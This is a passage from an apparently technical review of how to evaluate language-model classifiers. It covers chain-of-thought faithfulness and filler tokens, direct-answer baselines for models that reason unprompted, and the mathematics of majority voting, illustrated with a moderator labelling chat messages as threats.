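*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues more often than ordinary models do, but that the rate varies a lot from cue to cue.

A chain of thought that omits the hint may still contain reasons that affected the answer, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a chain can be faithful. For example, the senior moderator's opinion might lead the model to write about the word "kill", and that sentence might then produce the label. The explanation would be incomplete, but its reasons would still have influenced the answer.

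Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of the steps by changing them. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. If the final answer was now wrong, they counted the model as having followed the error.

Gemma 2 9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 57.9%. Jia and Mu conclude that a chain has little effect on the answer in easy tasks and more effect as tasks get harder. They found the same trend with Llama 3.1 8B.

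The result for hard tasks is convincing. On one set of multi-step arithmetic problems, changing a single number in the chain of thought led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, so the model was clearly using the written steps. The conclusion about easy tasks is doubtful. Sprague and colleagues tested the same Gemma model on GSM8K, and its accuracy rose from 24.9% when answering directly to 89.2% with a chain of thought, so the chain must contribute to the answer. When a step was altered, the model probably recomputed it from the question and the earlier steps without writing out the correction.

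The task most like the chat was "snarks", in which the model picks the sarcastic sentence out of two. The model followed the error 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any task in BIG-Bench Hard. Either the written reasons matter less for this kind of judgement, or the model is good at ignoring bad ones. Deleting the reasons and asking for the label would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that needed the reasons would do worse without them.

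### Dots in place of reasons

A chain of thought also gives the model more computation. The network runs once for every token it generates, and later tokens can use the results of earlier runs. The gain might therefore come from the length of the text rather than its content. Researchers can test this by replacing the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots.

Early evidence was against the idea that extra tokens alone produce the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that the commercial models of the time gained nothing from dots in place of a chain of thought. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that dots could match a chain of thought on certain artificial tasks, but only in small models with special training.

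Some large models now benefit from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between a question and its answer. The questions were chains of simple equations, in which each value depends on the one before. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these without filler and 61% with it, and Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less.

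So accuracy can nearly double even when the model writes out no reasoning. But another very large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained only 4 points on a letter puzzle and nothing on addition. All of the tasks involved arithmetic, looking up facts or manipulating letters, so it is unknown how much filler would help with a judgement about tone. It may well not help at all, since there are no intermediate results to work out.

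A moderator with access to an open model could test whether the gain comes from the reasons or just from the extra tokens by adding a third condition that replaces each token of the chain with a dot. If the model scores 80% directly, 82% with dots and 86% with reasons, then 2 of the 6 points gained came without any reasons. The other 4 are an imperfect measure of what the reasons contribute, because a long row of dots is unusual text and may confuse the model.

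### Useful gains and zero gains

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the improvement came from the reasons, the extra computation or a weaker bias. A moderator who wants fewer wrong labels can use the protocol that gives 86% if the gain is worth the longer replies.

Whether the model's stated reason is the real one matters when people rely on it. If the model bans someone and gives a reason, that person may appeal against the reason, and a second moderator may use it to decide whether the ban was fair. A six-point gain in accuracy doesn't show that the stated reason is the real one. The moderator could check one reason for one message at a time by removing the feature the model cites, for instance by changing "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" to "I'll be cross if you spoil the ending", and seeing whether the label changes.

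A gain of zero is just as easy to misread. It means only that asking for written reasoning, with this prompt and parser, did not raise accuracy on these items, not that the model can't reason. The task may need only one step, or the direct answers may already score about as high as the answer key allows. A reasoning model may also have worked through the message before giving its "direct" answer.

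Gains and losses on individual items can also cancel out, as they did between the two openings that Meincke and colleagues tried. Suppose that on 300 messages the chain corrects 18 wrong labels and makes 18 correct ones wrong. The gain is zero, but the model has changed its decision on 36 messages, which the moderator would want to read before choosing a prompt. With 36 changed decisions, the standard error of the gain is $\sqrt{36}/300$, or 2 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly lie between about −4 and +4 points.

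## The direct answer as a baseline: models that reason without being asked

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is the model's accuracy when it writes out its reasoning minus its accuracy when it answers directly, so it depends on the direct answers as much as on the chains. In the moderator's example, the model labelled 80% of the messages correctly when it answered directly and 86% when it wrote out its reasons. Suppose the direct prompt asks for one line with the label, but for many messages the model first writes something like "The sender is only annoyed about spoilers". The 80% then includes some of the benefit of reasoning, so the 6-point gain is smaller than the full benefit. A drug trial would have the same problem if half of the control group had taken the drug.

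Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much it matters that models reason without being asked. They first collected published claims that a prompting technique helps some models more than others. In 16 of the 20 comparisons with a direct-answer baseline, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning.

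That count includes papers in which models could have reasoned without being asked, and they probably did so in fewer. Four of the 16 papers, including Jason Wei and colleagues' original chain-of-thought paper, used demonstrations that showed only answers, which suppressed most unprompted reasoning in at least one of the experiments below. Some of the others tested techniques that have little to do with chain-of-thought reasoning, such as giving the model a persona.

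### Asking for the answer or starting it

Ariel and colleagues compare two ways of getting a direct answer. For the requested baseline, the evaluator tells the model to give only its final answer, then lets it write freely. For the forced baseline, the evaluator sends the same prompt but also writes the opening of the reply (prefilling) and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens. In the chat, the evaluator could begin the reply with "Label:", which leaves room for "threat" or "not a threat" and little else. Option scoring is even stricter, because the model doesn't write anything.

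Every answer in the study had to appear in a box, so the researchers forced a direct answer by starting the model's reply with the code that opens the box. One question involved dividing 10 by two thirds. When the researchers asked a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters for only the answer, it wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. When they started its reply with the box code, it wrote 12 tokens and got the answer wrong. With a chain of thought, it wrote 218 tokens and got the answer right.

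The main experiment used 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The researchers turned off the built-in reasoning mode in every model that had one. They tested the models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and on 398 competition problems with numeric answers from MATH-500 (a subset of MATH). They also tested 28 of the models on 25 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

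Each model answered every question under both baselines and with "Let's think step by step". Because wording and layout affect accuracy, the researchers drew 24 prompt templates at random, used each one in all three conditions, and averaged each model's gain across the templates.

### How often the models reasoned anyway

A requested answer is considered long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. Ariel and colleagues use $w$ for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. It averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

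A long answer does not always contain reasoning. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 check about 2,500 requested answers for at least one step that the question did not already state. It agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Almost no short answers contained such a step. It appeared in 63% of long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text such as a restatement of the question.

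Changing the sentence that asks for the answer changed how often the models reasoned. Nearly every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it said "Do not show any working under any circumstances". In every model whose $w$ varied by at least 20 percentage points across four milder wordings, requested accuracy rose with $w$. Average forced accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% whatever the wording. Since only one sentence of the prompt changed, this is good evidence that the unprompted reasoning raised the requested scores.

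None of these benchmarks is an ordinary text-classification dataset, and there is some reason to expect less unprompted reasoning in classification. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out an inference in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Across the models, such inferences were least common on yes-or-no questions and more common on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers rewrote the same questions to include candidate answers, the models more often gave only the answer.

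A prompt that lists "threat" and "not a threat" should therefore get more direct answers than a mathematics problem. But the BIG-Bench Hard tasks also restrict answers, mostly to letters or one of two words, and about 14% of the requested answers still contained reasoning (44% of the 32% that were long). The share could be lower or higher in the moderator's chat, and counting the long replies would give a good idea of it.

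### Estimating the hidden part of the gain

Let $C$ be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, $F$ its forced accuracy and $R$ its requested accuracy. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, that short ones are as accurate as forced answers, and that both kinds of question are equally hard. Then

$$R = wC + (1-w)F$$

and subtracting both sides from $C$ gives

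$$C - R = (1-w)(C - F)$$

If a model reasons in a share $w$ of its responses when asked for a direct answer, its measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting is only $1-w$ times the gain measured against forced direct answers.

Ariel and colleagues tried this on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. It gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. It gained 16.0 percentage points over the forced baseline, so the formula predicts a gain of $0.21 \times 16.0$, or about 3.4 points, over the requested baseline. The measured gain was 2.7, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9.

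This model reasoned in both conditions. Claude Opus 5 read 80 of the model's long mathematics answers, and all of them contained a reasoning step. The 2.7 alone therefore doesn't show that the model hardly needs to reason about competition mathematics.

The assumptions behind the formula are only roughly true. On MATH-500, the long requested answers of the 29 smaller models were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, chains scored 46.9% and forced answers 17.7%, so the long answers closed about 70% of the gap. This makes the formula's prediction too low. But models gave long answers more often on harder questions, where a chain probably adds more, which makes the prediction too high. The two errors may partly cancel out.

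The correction is easy to apply because calculating $w$ requires only the lengths of the replies. On mathematics, estimates from 50 questions correlated at 0.99 with those from the full set.

### Which model gains more

Unprompted reasoning would be a smaller problem if it lowered every model's gain by the same proportion, because the ranking would stay the same. Here are two invented models, one of which reasons in 80% of its requested answers:

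| | Forced | Requested | Chain of thought | Gain over forced | Gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, $w = 0.8$ | 30% | 70% | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| Model B, $w = 0$ | 50% | 50% | 80% | 30 | 30 |

Model A gains more than model B against the forced baseline but less against the requested one. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models this way. Switching the baseline reversed the order of about one pair in five on each benchmark (20% for GSM8K, 21% for MATH-500 and 18% for BIG-Bench Hard), while changing the prompt template but keeping the baseline reversed only 4% to 8%.

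Many of these reversals were between models with similar gains, but on MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of those still changed order. Reversals also occurred among six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, where changing the baseline changed the order in 9 of 45 comparisons across the three benchmarks.

Multiplying each forced gain by $1-w$ brought the ranking by forced gain much closer to the ranking by requested gain. The number of pairs that the two rankings ordered differently fell from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

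The choice of baseline also affects conclusions about which models benefit from a chain of thought. On MATH-500, models whose forced accuracy was 10 points higher gained about 11 points more from a chain of thought. With the requested baseline, the difference was 0.3 points. A researcher using the forced baseline would conclude that chains of thought help strong models most, but would find hardly any relation using the requested one. Kojima and colleagues claimed that gains grow with model size. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight series of related models under the requested baseline but only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and eight under the forced one.

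Chain-of-thought prompting still helped symbolic tasks more than others when the baseline changed from requested direct answers to forced ones. Within BIG-Bench Hard, symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks over the requested baseline and 18.2 points more over the forced one.

### Five examples that stopped the reasoning

The same problem can distort few-shot gains. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions in the prompt, each with its answer but no working. These examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points with the requested baseline but raised it by 2.87 points with the forced baseline.

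The examples had taught the models to answer briefly, reducing the share of requested answers that were long from 43.7% to 4.0%. The models lost the benefit of reasoning without being asked, and on average this loss was larger than any benefit from the examples. In the forced baseline, the models did no such reasoning, so the examples could not reduce it. An evaluator who saw only the −5.67 might have concluded that the examples confused the models about arithmetic.

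On BIG-Bench Hard, the five examples raised accuracy in the requested format by 21.7 points, but by only 1.4 points when the scorer also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Most of the 21.7-point gain therefore came from the models learning to put their answers in the box. A few-shot gain can also reflect a change in how much the model reasons.

The random-label control described earlier helps to separate these effects. Demonstrations with shuffled labels have the same format as correct ones, so they should suppress reasoning by about the same amount. The lost reasoning would then have little effect on the difference in scores between correct and random labels, and would show up in the difference between random labels and no demonstrations.

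### Side effects and a failed correction

Ariel and colleagues held back HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, until they had finished their other analyses. The baselines again reversed about 21% of pairs, but multiplying by $1-w$ did not help. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, and only 20% of the answers over 16 tokens contained any reasoning. Chains also had a median gain of only 0.7 points, so small differences were enough to change the order. Length should be a better sign of reasoning in the chat, where the longest permitted reply is "Label: not a threat".

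Forcing can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to written reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long requested answers to only 4% of the MATH-500 questions, so forcing had almost no written working to remove. Its accuracy was still 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers started its reply, even with the scorer that ignored format. Nobody has explained this difference. For this model, a gain would be 14.5 points smaller over the forced baseline than over the requested one, and that difference would not be evidence about its reasoning.

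With other models, starting the reply for them caused formatting errors. Ministral 3 8B had a forced accuracy of 17.8% on BIG-Bench Hard when answers had to be in the required format to count, and 48.5% when they did not. Its gain from a chain of thought was 59.6 points under the strict scoring and 33.8 under the lenient scoring.

A small gain from reasoning doesn't always mean the baseline already contained it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares forced answers with free reasoning on questions about future events. Free reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and the forced answer matched the most common free answer on 67% of the questions. Reasoning may help less with forecasting, as with judging the tone of a message.

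### Models whose reasoning cannot be switched off

Many models have a built-in reasoning mode, and turning it off often makes reasoning less frequent without eliminating it, so an evaluator may still not get direct answers. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that some reasoning still appears in the "no-think" mode of such models. A different training recipe cut the length of no-think replies on MATH500 by almost half, and the number of times "wait" appeared in them from 5,917 to 522. Google's developer documentation page *Thinking* warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text when its thinking budget is zero.

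Users can no longer turn off reasoning in some of the most capable models. The table draws on current developer documentation: Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| Developer | No off setting | Off setting available |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest effort levels |
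| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | None among its newest models |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls in between. It rejects the ordinary off setting but has another that turns off reasoning before the answer.

Ariel and colleagues write that a model reasoning without being asked gives a direct answer only if the evaluator asks for one or writes the start of it. Even these methods can fail with some models. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject prefilled replies, so an evaluator can't force a direct answer that way. Limiting the reply's length doesn't work for Gemini either, because Google counts the hidden reasoning towards the output limit, so a limit of 16 tokens could easily produce an empty reply. The evaluator can still ask for the label alone, but the model may reason at length before writing it.

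With these models, a evaluator using a zero-shot prompt no longer controls whether the answer is direct. According to Anthropic, its current models decide for each request whether to reason and how deeply, and may skip it for simple ones. A single zero-shot accuracy score over 300 chat messages could therefore combine immediate answers to obvious jokes with an answer to the parking message that followed long reasoning.

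If a model already reasons without being asked, adding "think step by step" to the prompt only lets an evaluator compare one amount of reasoning with another. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse prompts that try to elicit their internal reasoning in the reply. It is unclear whether an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt would trigger this, but evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong labels.

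The visible text doesn't reliably show how much these models reasoned. Anthropic's API, which programs use to send requests to the model, returns at most a summary of the reasoning, and by default its newest models return none. But Anthropic bills the hidden reasoning tokens as output, and Google's API reports them separately. An evaluator can use these token counts to estimate how often the model reasoned before giving a one-line label, much as Ariel and colleagues used reply length.

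### Choosing a baseline

The requested baseline suits a moderator who is choosing between two prompts for actual use. If the alternative to a chain-of-thought prompt is "Reply with one line only", the comparison should use exactly that prompt and keep any reasoning the model produces anyway, since the moderator would get that reasoning in practice too. The wording has to stay the same, because changing only the request reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on GSM8K.

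The forced baseline is better for a claim about how much written reasoning contributes to accuracy, if the interface allows prefilling. The evaluator should also compare the forced answers with short requested answers to the same questions. If their accuracy differs greatly in either direction, prefilling has probably changed something besides the reasoning.

A claim about which models benefit most should give both gains and each model's $w$. Using the wrong baseline can lead to a poor choice of models. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that can use chains of thought for only a third of its models, picks those with the largest forced gains, and asks the rest for the answer alone. On MATH-500, the chosen models gained an average of 13.2 points less than the best possible choice would have. Multiplying the forced gains by $1-w$ before choosing reduced this shortfall to 0.8 points. For a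 team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models, the researchers recommend using each baseline on half of the trial questions.

With a model that always reasons, the evaluator can compare its lowest and highest effort settings on the same prompt. If accuracy rises from 88% to 90%, the extra effort added 2 points. The total gain from reasoning remains unknown, because the model reasons at both settings.

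## Majority voting as a way to raise accuracy

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes a majority vote on their final answers. For arithmetic, they put eight worked examples in the prompt, sampled 40 replies at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and counted the first number after "The answer is" as each reply's vote.

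On GSM8K, majority voting over sampled chains of thought raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The baseline was a single chain of thought from greedy decoding, so the two methods differed in how they generated the chains as well as in whether they used a vote.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a problem's one correct answer can be reached in many ways, while faulty reasoning tends to end in different wrong answers. This is plausible for school mathematics, where a mistake can produce almost any number. But with two labels, there is only one possible wrong answer. Every run that misreads the spoiler message ends in "threat", so all the wrong runs agree with each other.

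Voting also does little for direct answers. If the first token determines the label and "not" has a probability of 0.73, as in the earlier example, a large vote will return "not a threat", the same answer greedy decoding gives in one run. With chains of thought, voting and greedy decoding can give different answers, because greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning while voting counts the answers from many. Temperature matters here too, because it affects which chains the model writes. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that the accuracy at which voting levels off depends on the temperature.

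### The effect of two more votes

Take an item with two possible labels, and suppose that each run is independent and gives the correct one with probability $p$. An evaluator has collected $2m-1$ votes, an odd number, and adds two more. These can change the decision only if the first votes were split as evenly as possible. If $m$ were right and $m-1$ wrong, two wrong votes overturn a correct decision. If $m-1$ were right and $m$ wrong, two right votes overturn an incorrect one. Subtracting the probability of the first event from that of the second gives

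$$A_{2m+1} - A_{2m-1} = (2p-1)\binom{2m-1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m$$

where $A_K$ is the probability that a vote over $K$ runs is correct. The binomial coefficient counts the ways in which $m$ of the $2m-1$ votes can be right.

Unless $p$ is 0 or 1, everything on the right except $2p-1$ is positive, so extra votes help if $p$ is above one half and hurt if it is below. For $p = 0.8$, going from one vote to three adds $0.6 \times 1 \times 0.16$, or 9.6 percentage points. For $p = 0.4$, it subtracts 4.8 points. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 100% for $p = 0.8$ and zero for $p = 0.4$. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes voting as "a mode amplifier". The mode is the model's most likely answer, and voting makes it win more often whether or not it is correct.

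The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same from run to run. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this using stored answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to the 500 problems of MATH-500. Each problem had 256 runs in each of five separate sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions hardly more than it would by chance, so the assumption seems safe for repeated runs of one model with one prompt.

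### Easy and hard items together

A real test set mixes items on which voting helps with items on which it hurts. Suppose half the items are easy, with $p = 0.8$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.4$:

| Votes | Easy items | Hard items | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 62.8% |
| 17 | 99.7% | 19.9% | 59.8% |
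| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Accuracy peaks at five votes, and by 17 votes it is lower than with one. After the first few votes, accuracy on easy items can barely improve, while accuracy on hard items keeps falling.

For a general mixture, let $\alpha$ be the share of easy items, $p_1$ the probability of a correct run on them, and $p_2$ the probability on the hard ones, with $p_1$ above one half and $p_2$ below it. Applying the formula to both groups shows that going from $2m-1$ to $2m+1$ votes raises accuracy exactly when

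$$\frac{\alpha(2p_1-1)}{(1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)} > \left[\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right]^m$$

In the example, the left side is 3 and the bracket is 1.5. The bracket's first three powers are 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375. Only the third exceeds 3, so the first two additions help and the third hurts.

The bracket is greater than 1 when $p_1 + p_2 > 1$, that is, when the chance of a correct answer is further from 1/2 on the easy items than on the hard ones. Its powers then grow without limit, so accuracy eventually falls. Accuracy rises first if the left side is larger than the bracket, and otherwise never rises. If $p_1 + p_2 < 1$, the powers shrink towards zero and accuracy eventually rises, though it falls at first if the left side is smaller than the bracket. An evaluator who tried three votes, saw a loss and stopped there could therefore have missed a later gain.

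Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had GPT-3.5 judge 500 factual claims from the AVERITEC dataset, choosing among four verdicts. As they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. When they separated the claims by difficulty, accuracy rose steadily on the easy ones and fell steadily on the hard ones. On one hard claim, the model gave the correct verdict in 34% of runs and the same wrong verdict in 56%.

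They attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard items described above, but the conditions in at least one version of the paper are inconsistent with the formula. The printed theorem implies that accuracy in the table's example should keep rising however many votes are added. The error comes from the proof, which treats the bracket's inverse as greater than 1 when $p_1 + p_2 > 1$. The paper's equation for the best number of votes is correct, however. It gives 5.4 for the example, and the nearest odd number is 5.

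### Why single-run accuracy doesn't predict the gain

Suppose two models each label 80% of the chat messages correctly in a single run. The first has an 80% chance of labelling each message correctly, so a majority vote over three runs raises its accuracy to 89.6%. The second gets the same 20% of messages wrong in every run, so voting can't change its accuracy. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) reports experiments on two-label tasks, including a case where the model with the lower single-run accuracy overtook the other after voting.

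The same paper shows how to predict the gain from voting by running each labelled item only twice. The evaluator counts how often both runs are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. If split pairs are more than twice as common as pairs with both runs wrong, a majority vote over three runs must be more accurate than a single run, whatever the mixture of easy and hard items.

Suppose the moderator runs 300 labelled messages twice and gets 220 pairs with both right, 60 split and 20 with both wrong. Single-run accuracy is 83.3%. Voting should help because there are more than twice as many split pairs as pairs with both wrong. Under Liu's bounds, the accuracy of a majority of three votes is between 85.3% and 90.9%. These bounds treat the counts as exact, so they leave out the uncertainty from having only 300 messages.

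### More than two labels

If a model gives the correct label in 40% of its runs and splits the rest equally among three wrong labels, each wrong label gets only 20%, so the correct label will win almost every vote taken over many runs. If there were only one wrong label, it would get 60% and the correct label would almost always lose.

How the wrong answers are distributed can therefore matter more than how many there are. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of 20 stored answers to a question, eight of them correct, from which an evaluator draws nine at random and takes a vote. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they are all different, it is right 97.8% of the time. If a log records only whether each run was right, an evaluator can't use it to tell these cases apart.

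Bay and Yearick measured how often voting finds the correct answer even when most runs are wrong. They used MATH-500, where answers are open-ended and errors can vary widely. Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct answer in more than half of its runs on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%. Accuracy with voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 votes. More than half of the problems solved by voting were ones on which the model was usually wrong.

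Voting can also produce the wrong decision when the correct votes are split between labels. Suppose the moderator replaces "not a threat" with two finer labels, "joke" and "exaggeration". If the model labels the spoiler message "threat" in 40% of runs, "joke" in 35% and "exaggeration" in 25%, a vote over many runs will return "threat", although 60% of the runs correctly gave a harmless label. Merging the two harmless labels before counting would reverse the decision, and an evaluator who cares only about threats should do so.

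The most common answer may also need many votes to establish itself. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a lower bound on the probability that it wins:

$$P(\text{most common answer wins}) \geq 1 - (n-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible answers, $K$ is the number of votes, and $\gamma$ is the most common answer's lead over the runner-up. On the hard AVERITEC claim, the wrong verdict led by 0.22 among four options, so the bound guarantees it a 95% chance of winning with 170 votes. The bound is cautious, and a direct calculation shows that about 50 votes are enough. Smaller votes depend more on chance, and with five votes the wrong verdict would win about 70% of the time.

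Majority voting cannot produce the correct answer if none of the runs contains it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took votes over 16 runs from three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 runs in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, every run was wrong.

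### A higher average and more losers than winners

An increase in average accuracy can hide losses on most of the items. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 chains of thought for each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond and compared the accuracy of a 64-run vote with that of a single run:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one run | 34.2% | 27.3% |
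| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Before the main analysis, Bahuguna set aside 151 of the questions and predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of them. The actual shares were 60.3% and 65.6%.

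Majority voting can raise average accuracy even if it lowers accuracy on most questions, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. If a model gets a question right in 10% of its runs, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. If it is right in 34% of runs and its other answers are divided among three wrong options, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 66 points.

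Voting lowered accuracy on most questions, but this sounds worse than it is, since many of them may have been questions the models rarely got right anyway. The losses of 46 and 47 points are more serious. A single run answered those questions correctly almost half the time, but a wrong answer was slightly more common, so voting almost always chose it.

Both models are small and have no built-in reasoning mode, and Llama's single-run accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Voting would presumably make stronger models less accurate on fewer questions. But it could still do so on borderline chat messages, however high a model's average accuracy. If a model labels a joke correctly in 45% of its runs, a single run wrongly flags the joke's author 55% of the time, while a majority vote over many runs does so almost every time.

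### Wrong answers that coincide

If voting among several labels works well only when wrong answers are scattered, anything that makes them coincide should weaken it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether a built-in reasoning mode does this. The study used the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which can answer with reasoning on or off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so training can't explain differences between them. Each model answered each question eight times in each mode, on three sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice sets.

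The study measures concentration with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random for the same question are identical. If a question has $n$ wrong runs and $n_a$ of them gave the answer $a$,

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If three of five wrong runs gave 12 and the other two gave 15, the index is $(3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1)/(5 \times 4)$, or 0.4. It is 1 if all the wrong answers are the same and 0 if they are all different.

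Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. The index rose from 0.650 to 0.771 for the 8-billion-parameter version on GPQA Diamond, and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32-billion-parameter version on MATH-500.

A model that reasons makes fewer mistakes, and the questions it still gets wrong are probably harder. If hard questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, the index would rise even if reasoning had no effect on how errors are distributed. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough of these questions, and the index rose in all nine, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 in the original comparison. Most of the individual differences were too uncertain to be convincing on their own, and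 the comparisons cover only two models, so the evidence comes from the consistent direction of the change. The result should be more likely to hold for other Qwen3 sizes than for other model families.

On a two-label task, the collision index is always 1, so reasoning can affect the threat classifier's vote only by changing how often each message gets the right label.

### Gains and the room for gains

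One would expect voting to help less when errors coincide, and at first sight it does. On MATH-500, going from one run to eight raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 1.1 percentage points and that of four models without reasoning by 3.5 points. (These include the Qwen3 models in both modes.) Althoubi rejects this comparison because the reasoning models were already at about 95% or above and had little left to gain. The study corrects for headroom by dividing each gain by the error rate before voting:

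$$\text{share of headroom gained} = \frac{A_8 - A_1}{1 - A_1}$$

With reasoning on, majority voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4%, a gain of 1.6 points out of a possible 5.2, or 31%. With reasoning off, it raised accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4%, a gain of 5.0 points out of a possible 15.6, or 32%. The share of the possible gain averaged 25.0% and 24.9% for the two groups of models, so the threefold difference between them disappears on this measure.

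According to Althoubi, reasoning has two effects on majority voting that roughly cancel. It makes errors in different runs coincide, which hurts the vote on questions the model usually gets wrong, but it also makes such questions rarer. Fewer than half of the runs were correct on 36.9% of questions without reasoning and 13.6% with it, averaged over the ten comparisons.

The second effect is well supported, but the evidence that coinciding errors make the vote less accurate is weaker. Among questions that a model got right in only a minority of runs, the vote was correct 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

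The correction treats every remaining error as one that voting could fix, although some questions have wrong answer keys and others are too hard for the model. It also rests on very few questions when accuracy is near its ceiling. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the 1.6 points on MATH-500 amount to eight questions.

### Smaller gains on newer models

Gains of 18 points, as reported in 2022, are now rare on the benchmarks where researchers first found them. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two Gemini 2.5 models, which Google has since replaced. Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from 20 runs, equivalent to one question out of 250. Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one run, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. A second model chose the most consistent answer from the runs, in place of a plain vote count.

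Loo considers 15 times the cost hard to justify for a gain of 1.6 points. That is reasonable for most uses, but the gain looks larger after the headroom correction. The extra runs removed four fifths of the errors, reducing them from 2% of the questions to 0.4%. The gain in points was small mainly because the model made so few errors to begin with.

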